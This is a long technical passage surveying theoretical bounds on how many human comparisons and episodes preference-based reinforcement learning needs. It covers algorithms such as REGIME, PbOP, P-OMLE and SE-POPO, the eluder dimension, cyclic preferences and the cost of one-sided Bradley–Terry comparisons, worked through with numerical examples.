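For tabular environments, Wang and colleagues combine the interface with UCBVI-BF, an algorithm that explores by adding a bonus to the estimated value of moves it has rarely tried. The owner compares single moves here instead of whole trajectories. She sees the robot make one move in one cell and decides whether she prefers it to a fixed move in a fixed cell. Without constants and logarithms, the bounds are

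$$\text{episodes: } \frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: } \frac{H^2(SA)^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}$$

If episodes in the grid last ten steps, then with 100 cells and four moves the bound on episodes is 1,000 × 400/ε² = 400,000/ε². The bound on comparisons is 100 × 400²/(α²ε²) = 16,000,000/(α²ε²). If the reward depends on only ten weights, d is about 10 instead of 400, and the bound on comparisons falls to 100 × 10²/(α²ε²) = 10,000/(α²ε²). On larger floors, the bound for ten weights stays the same, while the other two grow.

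| Cells | Episodes (× 1/ε²) | Comparisons, table (× 1/(α²ε²)) | Comparisons, ten weights (× 1/(α²ε²)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400,000 | 16,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 800,000 | 64,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,000,000 | 1,600,000,000 | 10,000 |

Separating the two kinds of learning reduces the number of questions people must answer when the reward is simpler than the environment. It doesn't help when the reward is a table, because the table has as many unknown entries as there are moves to try, and the bound on comparisons is far above the bound on episodes. Even with ten weights, the advantage on the smallest floor is modest. Two single moves differ in reward by at most 1, so 1/α² is about 26 in the Bradley–Terry model, and the bounds are about 260,000/ε² comparisons and 400,000/ε² episodes. On the floor with 1,000 cells, the episodes outnumber the comparisons by about fifteen to one.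 These ratios ignore the constants in both bounds, so they are a better guide to the trend than to the actual numbers.

The figure for the table is also higher than necessary, because the extra repetitions guard against errors in inferring from one trajectory to another, and in a table an answer about one entry is never used to infer another. Asking about each of the 400 entries until it is known to within about ε/10 would take roughly 400 × 100/(α²ε²) = 40,000/(α²ε²) comparisons. This number grows in proportion to SA, as does the better of Xu and colleagues' two bounds.

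When the owner compares whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues use a different learning algorithm, OMLE, which keeps a set of plausible models of the environment and acts on the most promising one. For a linear reward, the number of comparisons grows as d³/(α²ε²), which still has no term for the environment. They also give a version that asks a question every round. Its bound grows more slowly with the complexity of the reward, but depends on how hard the environment is to learn.

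### Exploring first and asking afterwards

The interface still needs the owner to be available during training, because nobody knows in advance when the candidates will disagree. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, REGIME, needs her only once, after the robot has gathered all its trajectories.

The robot first explores without any reward and builds a model of where its moves lead. For each policy, the model has to predict the next state well on average over the situations that the policy reaches, so errors about a cell do little harm if no policy visits it often.

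The algorithm then uses this model to decide which policies to compare. It calculates the average features φ̂(π) that each policy would produce and looks for the pair

$$(\pi^0,\pi^1) = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} \;\big\|\hat\phi(\pi)-\hat\phi(\pi')\big\|_{\hat\Sigma^{-1}}$$

The matrix Σ̂ records the feature differences of the pairs chosen so far, and using its inverse gives more weight to directions in which those pairs differ little. The algorithm adds the new difference to Σ̂ and repeats the search until it has N pairs. These steps are all computation and don't involve the robot or its owner.

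Suppose that, in the example where the reward depends on distance and carpet time, any two policies differ either by one unit of distance or by half a unit of carpet time, and that Σ̂ starts as the identity matrix. The squared norm is 1 for a pair that differs in distance and 0.25 for a pair that differs in carpet time, so the algorithm first chooses pairs that differ in distance. After three such pairs, the squared norm for distance has also fallen to 0.25. From then on the algorithm divides its choices evenly between the two kinds of pair, so about 500 out of 1,000 questions concern the carpet, compared with only 10 in the earlier example with fixed data.

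Next, the robot runs both policies in each pair once, and the owner judges the N pairs of trajectories in a single batch. The algorithm fits the weights by maximum likelihood and returns the policy with the highest fitted reward in the learned model. This last step could use any other efficient reinforcement learning algorithm instead.

If the limits on features and weights are fixed, and each of the H steps has its own d weights, the theorem gives

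$$N \;\propto\; \frac{H^5 d^2\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithms. The numbers of states and actions are absent because the robot pays for the model entirely in episodes. A more complicated environment takes longer to model to the required accuracy, but the owner has nothing to do in the meantime. Once the model is good enough, the remaining uncertainty concerns only the weights.

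The factor d² is consistent with the bound for fixed data, dΛ²/ε². By always choosing the least-covered direction, REGIME keeps the coverage factor Λ² to roughly d, the number of weights, for every policy, including the still unknown best one.

Zhan and colleagues compare their result with that of Pacchiano and colleagues for a tabular environment with a linear reward. Leaving out the horizon and the limits on features and weights, both methods need

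$$\frac{S^2Ad + d^2/\alpha^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

pairs of trajectories. The earlier method also needs an answer about each pair, whereas REGIME needs only d²/(α²ε²) answers. In the grid with ten features, S²Ad is 400,000 and d² is 100, so the difference can be enormous. It depends on α, however. Once 1/α exceeds about 63, the second term is larger than the first, and REGIME saves less than half of the questions. In the Bradley–Terry model, this happens when two trajectories can differ by a little more than 4 in reward.

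REGIME also works in some environments with too many states to list. In a *linear* environment, the probability that a move leads to a given state depends linearly on the same d features as the reward does. With a suitable set of policies, the number of episodes grows roughly as d⁶ and the number of answers roughly as d², and neither depends on the number of states. In both settings the robot collects its trajectories without knowing the reward, so a second owner with different tastes could judge the same pairs without the robot running new episodes.

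Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also collect trajectory pairs in batches and use optimal experimental design to select the most informative pairs. Their algorithm explores by randomising, which avoids the difficult computations that optimistic methods like OMLE require.

### Many policy updates for each round of questions

Language model developers usually train with policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy through many small changes to its parameters. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* analyses one such algorithm and derives the share of episodes that people must judge.

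In each phase of the algorithm, the robot samples trajectories from its past policies, and the owner compares M of them with trajectories from a fixed baseline policy. The algorithm fits a reward model to her answers, then updates the policy T times without changing that model. It adds a reward bonus for situations that earlier policies rarely visited, so in later phases the robot reaches new parts of the environment and the owner judges its behaviour there too.

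Each of the T updates requires many trajectories to estimate how good the current policy is. The error in these estimates shrinks at the same rate as the error from the owner's answers, so one update needs about as many trajectories as one phase needs comparisons. The number of comparisons is therefore about 1/T of the number of trajectories. This is consistent with the results of Christiano and colleagues, whose agents needed human judgements on less than 1% of their experience.

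The owner can still have a lot to do when the share is low, as the paper's experiment shows. The environment has 22 states and five actions, and the answers are simulated. The agent has to choose the one good action at every step to reach the end of a chain, where the main reward is. The experiment has 30 phases with 2,500 comparisons each, or 75,000 in total. The paper's formula for the number of trajectories gives the following results for the three values of T.

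| Updates per phase (T) | Comparisons | Trajectories | Comparisons per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75,000 | 7.7 million | 1.0% |
| 100 | 75,000 | 15.2 million | 0.5% |
| 200 | 75,000 | 30.2 million | 0.25% |

The share falls because the agent uses more trajectories while the number of questions stays the same. The agent did about as well as one that could see the true rewards, but 75,000 comparisons is a lot for a table with 110 entries, at nearly 700 per entry. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than REGIME's. The part of the error that comes from the owner's answers falls only as the fourth root of M, so halving it takes sixteen times as many comparisons per phase if everything else stays fixed. With REGIME, halving ε takes four times as many comparisons.

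### Learning without a reward model

The methods described so far store people's answers in a reward model or a set of candidate rewards and reuse them. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that doesn't store or reuse answers in this way. It makes a small random change to the policy's parameters and runs the policy with and without the change, using the same random seed. Many evaluators then compare the two trajectories. The method converts the fraction who prefer each one into a reward difference, then averages over many random changes to estimate which adjustment would improve the policy.

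The method must also meet a strict safety requirement. Every policy it runs during training, including the experimental ones, has to satisfy a set of constraints, such as a limit on toxic responses. Evaluators therefore also give yes-or-no judgements of whether single trajectories are safe. With d now standing for the number of policy parameters, the bounds without logarithms are

$$\text{trajectories: } \varepsilon^{-6} + d^3\varepsilon^{-5} \qquad\qquad \text{questions: } \varepsilon^{-8} + d^5\varepsilon^{-7}$$

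Halving ε multiplies the first term by 64 for trajectories and by 256 for questions. Both terms come from the safety judgements. Training takes about ε⁻² updates, and before each one the method must estimate how far the policy is from violating a constraint. It divides by this distance, so a small error has a large effect near the limit, and each estimate needs about ε⁻⁴ trajectories to be accurate enough.

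Each trajectory then needs about ε⁻² evaluators, because inverting the link function on a handful of answers gives a biased estimate, and the bias shrinks only in proportion to the number of evaluators. Chen and colleagues attribute this extra factor to human feedback, since an earlier method with numerical reward and safety signals also needs about ε⁻⁶ trajectories. Fitting a reward model avoids the problem because it can combine single answers about thousands of different trajectories. The comparison with REGIME still does not isolate what a reward model saves, since REGIME has no safety requirement.

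The paper describes the leading terms as independent of the number of parameters, d, but in the bound on questions, the leading term is the larger one only at extreme accuracy. Ignoring constants, ε⁻⁸ exceeds d⁵ε⁻⁷ only if ε is below 1/d⁵, which is 1/32,768 for a policy with eight parameters. At any ordinary accuracy the second term is larger, and it grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters.

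In their experiment with a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they trained eight parameters and kept the rest of the model fixed. Two existing models that score helpfulness and harmlessness provided the simulated judgements. Over three runs, the average helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74, and no policy broke the constraint according to the estimated safety scores. A competing method that also works without a reward model reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies during training were unsafe. With 300 updates, 512 pairs per update and 256 simulated evaluators per pair, a full run used about 39 million comparisons for helpfulness alone.

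## What replaces the number of states when the reward is a general function?

Developers usually train a neural network as the reward model, and training changes its features as well as its weights, so the feature dimension d has no fixed value. Theorists instead measure the *class* of candidate rewards, which contains every reward the learner considers possible. The logarithm of the class's size determines how many comparisons the learner needs to fit a reward to existing data. If the agent has to find the informative behaviours itself, the number of comparisons also depends on the class's *eluder dimension*.

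### The size of the class

Suppose the class has N candidates, one of them true. A wrong candidate can fit the answers better than the true one by chance, but this becomes exponentially less likely as comparisons accumulate. If its predicted probabilities are typically off by Δ, the chance after n comparisons is roughly e^(−nΔ²). The chance that any of the N candidates with an error of this size comes out ahead is at most N times that. Keeping it below δ takes, up to constants,

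$$n \approx \frac{\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

Squaring the number of candidates therefore only doubles the log N term.

If the class is infinite, the *covering number* takes the place of N. It is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within a chosen distance of one of them. Ten values per entry are enough to know each of the 400 entries in the robot's table to within 0.05. The covering number is then at most 10^400, whose natural logarithm is about 920. For a linear reward with ten weights on the same scale, the logarithm is about 23. The logarithm grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, so for a linear reward it is proportional to the factor d in the earlier bounds. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound of this kind for fixed data, again multiplied by a coverage factor.

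### The eluder dimension

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to measure how long a class of functions can keep surprising a learner that explores. A behaviour x is *ε-independent* of the earlier behaviours x₁, …, x_k if the class contains two functions f and g with

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(f(x_j)-g(x_j)\big)^2}\;\le\;\varepsilon \qquad\text{but}\qquad |f(x)-g(x)|>\varepsilon$$

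A behaviour x is ε-independent of the behaviours the learner has already seen if two candidate reward functions almost agree on all of those behaviours but differ by more than ε on x. The ε-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every behaviour is ε′-independent of the ones before it.

The eluder dimension of the robot's table is 400 at any ε below 1, one for each entry. Every entry can be a surprise, whatever the order, because two tables can agree on all the earlier entries and differ at the current one. No entry can be a surprise twice, because two tables that differ there by more than ε already differed there the first time.

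For a linear reward θ·x, let the features and the weights each have length at most 1. The difference between two candidates is w·x, where w has length at most 2. If ε were zero, w would have to be perpendicular to all earlier behaviours, so only a behaviour outside the space they span could be a surprise, and there could be at most d. For a positive ε, define

$$V = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}I + \sum_{j} x_j x_j^{\top}$$

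If x is a surprise, then wᵀVw is at most 2ε² while (w·x)² is more than ε². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, xᵀV⁻¹x is more than 1/2. Adding x to the sum multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x, so each surprise raises it by a factor of more than 3/2. But behaviours of length at most 1 can't raise the determinant that fast for long. After n surprises,

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^{n} \le \left(1+\frac{4n}{d\,\varepsilon^2}\right)^{d}$$

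This allows at most about 22 surprises per weight for ε = 0.1 and about 26 for ε = 0.05. The eluder dimension of a linear reward therefore grows as d times the logarithm of 1/ε, and *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows that no better rate is possible.

They also show that a class can have a small eluder dimension even when a linear or generalized linear model would need a huge number of features to represent it. Suppose there are 40 yes-or-no properties, and a judge has a secret list of some of them. She likes a response if an even number of the properties on her list apply to it. The eluder dimension of this class is at most 40. Writing the same rewards as a weighted sum of features would take more than a million features, even with an increasing link function applied to the sum.

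Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they don't determine its absolute level. Wang and colleagues therefore add an unknown constant to every candidate reward function. For a linear reward, this constant counts as one more weight. For a general class with eluder dimension d, they prove only that adding the constant raises the dimension to at most about d^1.5 · H/ε.

### One good response in a million

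The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a language model can give a million responses to a prompt, and exactly one has reward 1 while the rest have reward 0. The class contains a million candidate reward functions, one for each response that could be the good one, so its log-size is log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. If the judge could tell the learner which half of the remaining responses contains the good one, the learner could find it with twenty such answers.

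But each comparison covers only two responses. If the judge always picks the good response when she sees it and otherwise picks at random, a knockout tournament takes 999,999 comparisons. No method can do much better, because in 250,000 comparisons she sees at most half of the responses, and there is an even chance that the good one is in the other half. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would pick the good response only 73% of the time, so the learner would also have to repeat comparisons.

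The eluder dimension reflects this difficulty. For each response before the last, one candidate reward function makes that response the good one, and another makes the last response the good one. The two agree on every earlier response and differ by 1 on this one, so the eluder dimension is about a million. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) uses this class, with numerical rewards, to distinguish learning to predict from learning to optimise. The class has a VC dimension, the usual measure of how much data prediction takes, of 1, but the agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of options. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) also treats the size of a finite class and its eluder dimension as separate quantities.

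With fixed data, the log-size is the right measure if the data cover the good response, because the learner doesn't have to search for it. If that response appears in every tenth comparison and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, each appearance raises the true candidate's log-likelihood by about 0.11 on average, relative to a candidate whose good response is not in the pair. For a million candidates, the log-size is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, so about 125 appearances, or 1,250 comparisons, are usually enough.

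### PbOP and P-OMLE

An algorithm that explores needs a number of questions that depends on the product of the two measures. At any point it can discard the candidates that fit the answers poorly, and any two survivors then differ by a total squared error of at most about log N over all the questions so far. Suppose that in K of these questions the survivors still disagreed by more than ε. If the eluder dimension is d, at least one of the K questions depends on about K/d separate batches of earlier ones. Two survivors that disagree by more than ε about that question must also have a squared disagreement of more than ε² on each batch. The total can't exceed log N, so K/d is at most about log N/ε², and

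$$K \;\lesssim\; \frac{d\,\log N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) describe their result in *Human-in-the-loop* as the first theoretical result for preference-based reinforcement learning with general functions. Their algorithm, PbOP, learns a preference function instead of fitting a reward. This function gives the probability that the judge prefers one trajectory to another. PbOP also learns a model of how actions change the state. Each round has three steps.

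1. PbOP fits both functions by least squares and keeps all candidates that fit nearly as well.
2. It lists the policies that, as far as it can tell, no other policy clearly beats.
3. It runs the two listed policies about which it is most uncertain, and the judge compares the two trajectories.

Regret here measures win rates instead of rewards. For each policy that PbOP runs, it is the amount by which the best policy's chance of beating it exceeds 1/2. After K rounds the total is at most, without logarithms of K,

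$$\sqrt{d_P\,H\,K\log N_P}\;+\;\sqrt{d_T\,K\log N_T}$$

where d_T and N_T are the eluder dimension and covering number for preferences, and d_P and N_P are those for the dynamics. The numbers of states and actions don't appear. If both functions are linear, the logarithms are about equal to the numbers of weights, and the bound matches a lower bound up to logarithms and a factor of √H.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues describe PbOP as computationally inefficient, because it has to search over policies that may depend on the whole history of an episode. The link function can also inflate d_T. If the preference function is a link applied to a weighted sum, their bound on d_T includes the square of the ratio between the link's steepest and flattest slopes. For the logistic curve with reward differences of up to 4, the ratio is about 14 and its square is about 200.

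P-OMLE, an algorithm from Wang and colleagues that does use rewards, addresses a weakness of their Preference-to-Reward interface. When the interface runs with OMLE, its bound grows with the cube of the eluder dimension d. Two of the three factors of d come from the interface and appear with any algorithm. The third arises because OMLE tolerates reward errors of only about ε/√d, and estimating each reward √d times more accurately takes d times as many answers.

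The bound for P-OMLE keeps only one factor of d because the algorithm never turns answers into numerical rewards. Each round, it asks for one comparison between the new trajectory and a fixed one. It discards a candidate reward function if the likelihood of all the answers so far is too far below their likelihood under the best candidate. Since this test pools all the answers, no single answer has to be accurate. The bound instead includes the logarithm of the number of candidates.

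P-OMLE's disadvantage is that the number of questions again depends on the dynamics, as with the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, because the judge answers a question in every round. P-OMLE always runs the policy that looks best under the most favourable combination of reward and dynamics not yet ruled out, so it may keep choosing poor policies until it has learned both.

| Algorithm | Growth in the number of questions | Depends on the dynamics |
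|---|---|---|
| Interface with OMLE | d³/(α²ε²) | no |
| P-OMLE | H²d log N/(α²ε²) + H²d_P log N_P/ε² | yes |
| PbOP | d_T log N_T/ε² + H d_P log N_P/ε² | yes |

In the table, N is the number of candidate rewards and α is the minimum slope of the link function. For PbOP, ε is an error in win rate. P-OMLE runs one exploration policy per round.

For a linear reward, log N is about d, so the reward term changes from d³ to H²d², which is quadratic in d rather than linear. Leaving out logarithms, the new term is smaller only if d is larger than H². In the grid with ten features and 20 steps, d³ is 1,000 and H²d² is 40,000. For a language model with GPT-3's 12,288 features and one-step episodes, P-OMLE's bound is lower by a factor of about 12,000, and there are no dynamics to learn.

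### Neural networks

These guarantees are useful only if the eluder dimension is small, and for neural networks it can be enormous. A *ReLU*, a common building block of such networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Li and colleagues consider a reward made of a single ReLU,

$$r(x)=\max\big(0,\; u\cdot x-(1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

where x and u are lists of d numbers with length 1. The reward is zero except in a small cap around the direction u, and reaches ε at its centre. Now take many directions, spaced so that no cap contains the centre of another. If any one of them could be the good one, all the others have reward zero, exactly as in the example with a million responses. There is room for at least (1/(2ε))^(d/2) such directions. For ε = 0.05 and twelve inputs, that makes a million, although the unit has only 13 parameters and its log-size is well under 100.

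Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) independently proved a similar result in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. They also showed that for one-layer ReLU networks with d inputs, any algorithm needs on the order of ε^−(d−2) trials in the worst case to find an option within ε of the best, even with exact numerical rewards. With twelve inputs, halving ε multiplies the number of trials by about 1,000. Learning from comparisons is no easier, because anyone who knows two rewards can simulate the judge's choice between them.

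Another of their theorems concerns algorithms that explore by optimism, as P-OMLE does. If the true reward is linear but the learner allows for two-layer networks, an optimistic algorithm can still need exponentially many trials. It keeps testing caps that might contain a high reward, and each test rules out only a tiny part of the class. A learner that assumed a linear reward would avoid this search, so the extra trials come from the range of rewards the learner considers possible.

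One reply to these results is that ReLU is a special case, since it is flat for negative inputs. If a single unit's output is strictly increasing, with a slope bounded away from zero, the eluder dimension is again roughly proportional to d. But this doesn't extend to deeper networks. Dong and colleagues point out that a few leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope where a ReLU is flat, can together reproduce an ordinary ReLU, so the eluder dimension is exponential again with only two layers.

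A second reply relies on very wide networks. In the kernel regime, such a network changes so little during training that it behaves like a linear function of a fixed, possibly infinite set of features. Li and colleagues report that for such function classes the eluder dimension is equivalent to the *information gain*, which extends the count of features to infinite sets and can be small if a few directions account for most of the variation. NeuralUCB, an algorithm for this regime, has a guarantee that depends on a similar "effective dimension". But Dong and colleagues note that the effective dimension must also be exponential on their hard problems, since no algorithm can solve them quickly. The reply therefore works only for rewards with a low effective dimension, which features from a pretrained model may help to provide.

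Dong and colleagues propose the more modest goal of finding a local maximum, which is a policy that no small change would improve. The number of trials their algorithm needs depends on the complexity of the class, not on the dimension of the actions. However, the algorithm assumes exact numerical rewards, whereas human comparisons are noisy and not numerical. They also prove that when rewards are noisy, a guarantee that doesn't depend on the dimension is impossible in general.

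A large eluder dimension in an upper bound also does not prove that a particular problem is hard. Li and colleagues cite several works in which guarantees based on the eluder dimension are too loose. In the hard examples, all the reward lies in a tiny region and nothing indicates where that region is, whereas a judge of real responses can often tell which of two mediocre answers is better.

In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue, as a more practical objection, that nobody can compute the existing bounds for a class of unknown complexity. The coverage factor for general rewards involves a maximum over the entire class and the true reward, which the learner doesn't know. The error bound in an earlier extension to nonlinear rewards by Zhu and colleagues doesn't depend on the complexity of the class, but it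 doesn't shrink to zero even with unlimited data.

Their alternative uses the gradient of the fitted reward with respect to its parameters. For each pair of trajectories, they subtract one gradient from the other, then build a matrix from these differences as Zhu and colleagues do from features. If the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is positive and there are enough comparisons, the error in the parameters is bounded and tends to zero as the number of comparisons grows. The bound gives no information about the error if that eigenvalue is zero.

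For large networks, the smallest eigenvalue is normally zero. Each comparison adds one direction to the matrix, so with fewer comparisons than parameters, some direction remains untested. A reward model with a billion parameters would need at least a billion comparisons before the bound gave any number. The paper's experiment, on a simulated running robot, used a reward with 84 parameters and labels generated from the programmed reward. The model started with 100 comparisons. Adding 50 more chosen to raise the smallest eigenvalue increased its accuracy on a set of 10,000 from 73% to 96%, while random additions increased it to 77%. The eigenvalue can guide data collection for a small model, but the bound isn't usable for a large one.

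### Preferences that fit no reward

All the bounds based on rewards fail if the judge's preferences form a cycle. Suppose she prefers route A to B 90% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. No reward can produce these choices, and each route usually loses to one of the others.

Wang and colleagues use the *von Neumann winner* as the goal in such cases. It is a policy, usually a random mixture, that has at least an even chance against every other policy. Formally, if M(τ, τ′) is the probability that the judge prefers τ to τ′, it is the policy that both players choose in an equilibrium of the game

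$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi,\;\tau'\sim\pi'}\big[M(\tau,\tau')\big]$$

In the example, the winner takes route A with probability 2/7, B with 1/7 and C with 4/7. Against A, it loses most of the time when it takes B and wins slightly more often than not when it takes C, and the two effects cancel out. Its wins and losses also cancel out against B and against C.

A von Neumann winner always exists. If a reward explains the choices and the environment is deterministic, the von Neumann winner is the policy with the highest average reward. In a random environment, the two can differ. In the earlier example of two policies, the one that always earns 1 is the von Neumann winner, although the one that occasionally earns 6 has the higher average reward.

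The cost of finding it depends on what the judge looks at. If only the final state matters, as when she judges a kitchen by how clean it is at the end, two copies of the agent can play against each other. Each runs an episode, the judge compares the results, and the preferred copy receives a reward of 1 and the other 0. Each copy uses an algorithm designed for rewards that an opponent may change at will. In a tabular environment this takes on the order of

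$$\frac{H^3S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, where ε is now the permitted distance from equilibrium. That is larger by a factor of HS than the better bound of Xu and colleagues, which assumes consistent preferences. With linear features in place of a table, the best bound in the paper is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, so halving ε multiplies it by 128.

If the whole trajectory matters, an adaptation of OMLE needs about d_M log N_M/ε² comparisons plus a term for the dynamics, where d_M and N_M describe the class of possible preference functions. This bound has the same form as P-OMLE's, but without the factor 1/α², because the algorithm estimates win rates directly. However, the class can be much larger, since a table of rewards for 1,000 behaviours has 1,000 entries, while a table of preferences has 499,500, one for each pair. PbOP's guarantee also covers cyclic preferences. Chen, Zhong and colleagues assume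 that some policy has at least an even chance against every other, and Wang and colleagues point out that such a policy always exists if policies may be random, so both groups are looking for the same policy.

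## Why do long trajectories and one-sided comparisons cost more?

When one behaviour is much better than the other, the judge picks it almost every time, so each answer reveals little about how much better it is. Most of the bounds so far include a constant for this effect, based on the smallest slope of the link function. This slope is γ in the bound for fixed data and α in the bounds of Wang and colleagues, and many papers write κ for its inverse. For long trajectories, the constant can be larger than all the other factors combined.

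### How flat the logistic curve becomes

In the Bradley–Terry model, the slope at a reward difference of x is the product of the probabilities of the two possible answers. Multiplying out gives a formula that also appears in *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026):

$$\sigma'(x)=\sigma(x)\big(1-\sigma(x)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{x}}=\frac{1}{2+e^{x}+e^{-x}}$$

The inverse slope is therefore 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ. It is 4 when the options are equally good, about 5 at a difference of 1, about 150 at 5 and about 22,000 at 10.

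The inverse slope converts an error in the estimated probability into an error in the reward difference. If the learner misjudges the probability by 0.001, its estimate of the reward difference is off by 0.004 when the options are equal and by about 0.15 when their rewards differ by 5. When they differ by 10, the same error means the learner can't rule out any difference above about 7.

The table shows how many answers about one pair it takes to estimate the reward difference with a standard error of 0.5.

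| Reward difference | Better option wins | Inverse slope | Answers, Bradley–Terry judge | Answers, 10% of them random | Answers, worst-case formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 20 | 26 | 26 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 600 | 5,900 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 88,000 | 114 million | 485 million |

If a judge follows the model exactly, the number of answers needed is proportional to the inverse slope, because one-sided answers are also less noisy. The worst-case formula grows with the square of the inverse slope because it combines the flattest slope with the noise of an even comparison, although no single pair has both. Many bounds, including those with a factor of 1/α², combine them in the same way.

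The square is less pessimistic for real people if they answer 10% of questions at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, because the random answers hide the much rarer mistakes that would reveal the size of the difference.

### Total reward grows with the horizon

If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two H-step trajectories can differ by as much as H. The inverse slope can then reach about 150 for five steps, 22,000 for ten and 485 million for twenty. Zhan and colleagues' bound on the number of questions for REGIME includes the square of the largest inverse slope as a factor, which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for the robot's twenty-step episodes.

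Measuring rewards in smaller units doesn't help, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the unit so that an option whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. If we divide all the rewards by twenty, we have to make the link function twenty times steeper to describe the same judge. The range of rewards therefore measures how decisive the judge is, and the exponential growth depends on the assumption that she becomes more decisive as trajectories get longer.

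Most pairs of trajectories also differ in total reward by much less than the worst case. Suppose the reward at each step is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Two trajectories of twenty steps then typically differ by about 1.8, which gives an inverse slope of about 8. But a good policy earns more than a poor one at every step. If a trained robot averages 0.8 per step and an untrained one 0.5, the gap after twenty steps is 6 and the inverse slope is about 400.

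Comparing every new trajectory with the same poor trajectory makes this worse as the robot improves. The Preference-to-Reward interface of Wang and colleagues compares each new trajectory with one from an episode of random moves. A trajectory better than the random one by 6 loses to it about 25 times in 10,000 comparisons, and one better by 7 loses about 9 times. If the owner compared these two better trajectories directly, she would pick the better of them 73% of the time.

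### When no number of answers is enough

One of the two impossibility results of Wang and colleagues concerns a link function that the learner doesn't know. Suppose the robot can end up at its charger, in the hall or on the stairs. The owner prefers the charger to the hall 70% of the time, the hall to the stairs 80% of the time, and the charger to the stairs 90.3% of the time. One door always leads to the hall. The other leads to the charger with probability 0.61 and to the stairs with probability 0.39. (The printed proof has these two probabilities the other way round, but the argument works only in this order.)

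With the logistic link, the charger is worth 0.847 more than the hall and the stairs are worth 1.386 less, so the second door is worse than the first by 0.024 on average. The paper also constructs a link that is straight for small differences and flatter for larger ones. With that link, the charger is worth 0.2 more, the stairs are worth 0.3 less, and the second door is better by 0.005. Both links fit all three frequencies, so even unlimited answers can't show which door is best. In this example, however, the wrong door is worse by at most 0.024 on average.

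The other result is the one illustrated earlier with routes A and B. If chance affects the outcome and the owner never makes a mistake, her answers can't show how much a good run of B is worth, and the loss from choosing the wrong route can be large.

This example also shows why the number of answers needed can grow exponentially when the judge makes mistakes. If we multiply all the rewards by ten, A earns 10, a bad run of B earns nothing and a good run of B earns either 15 or 30. An owner who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers A to a good run of B about once in 150 comparisons if the run is worth 15, and almost never if it is worth 30. The robot therefore needs a few hundred answers before a lack of mistakes is informative. If we multiply the original rewards by twenty, the owner prefers A to the less valuable good run only about once in 22,000 comparisons. Choosing different pairs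 doesn't help, because the only other informative comparison is between a good and a bad run of B, where mistakes are even rarer. For any algorithm, even one that knows the link, the required number of answers therefore grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards.

### Can a learner avoid the exponential factor by choosing better comparisons?

The example depends on chance, because the robot can choose route B but can't choose whether a run of B goes well. A language model can produce exactly the response it selects, so learning only requires finding the best response, without estimating how much better it is than a bad one. Researchers have disagreed about whether the exponential factor is necessary in this setting.

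Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call exponential dependence on the reward range "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and note that all earlier guarantees have it. In their theorem, the error bound has a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of total reward, so the number of comparisons needed has a factor of e^(4R). The theorem assumes that the learner's class of policies contains the best one and that no policy in the class differs too much from the starting model.

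Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, describe this view as a conjecture and refute it for a class of one-step problems. They trace the exponential factor to the second response in each comparison. If that response always comes from a weak starting model, nearly every new response beats it. A new response whose reward is 9 higher loses about 12 in 100,000 comparisons, and one whose reward is 10 higher loses about 5. Such one-sided comparisons are common when a question has a single correct answer.

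Their algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the weak opponent in stages.

1. The starting model supplies the second response in every comparison.
2. The algorithm looks for a policy that beats this opponent nearly as often as the best policy would. It explores by favouring policies that could plausibly have a high win rate, instead of those that could have a high reward.
3. The resulting policy becomes the new opponent, and the search starts again.

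Each stage needs to estimate win rates only roughly. While the opponent is far below the best response, the best response wins almost every time. A policy with a win rate close to that must itself be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount. A win rate of 73%, for instance, corresponds to an improvement of 1. After about R stages the opponent is good enough that the new policy's responses are no longer much better than it. At that point a small gap in win rate also means a small gap in reward. For any response that is at most 1 better than the opponent's, the paper proves that

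$$\text{shortfall in reward}\;\le\;20\,R\times\text{shortfall in win rate}$$

The total number of comparisons grows as

$$\frac{d\,R^{7}\log N}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

where N is the number of candidate rewards. With a range of 10, R⁷ is 10 million, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁷ for e^(4R). But the seventh power is still large. A bound with a single factor of e^R, which is how the Bradley–Terry column in the table above grows, would be smaller than one with R⁷ for any range between about 1.2 and 21.

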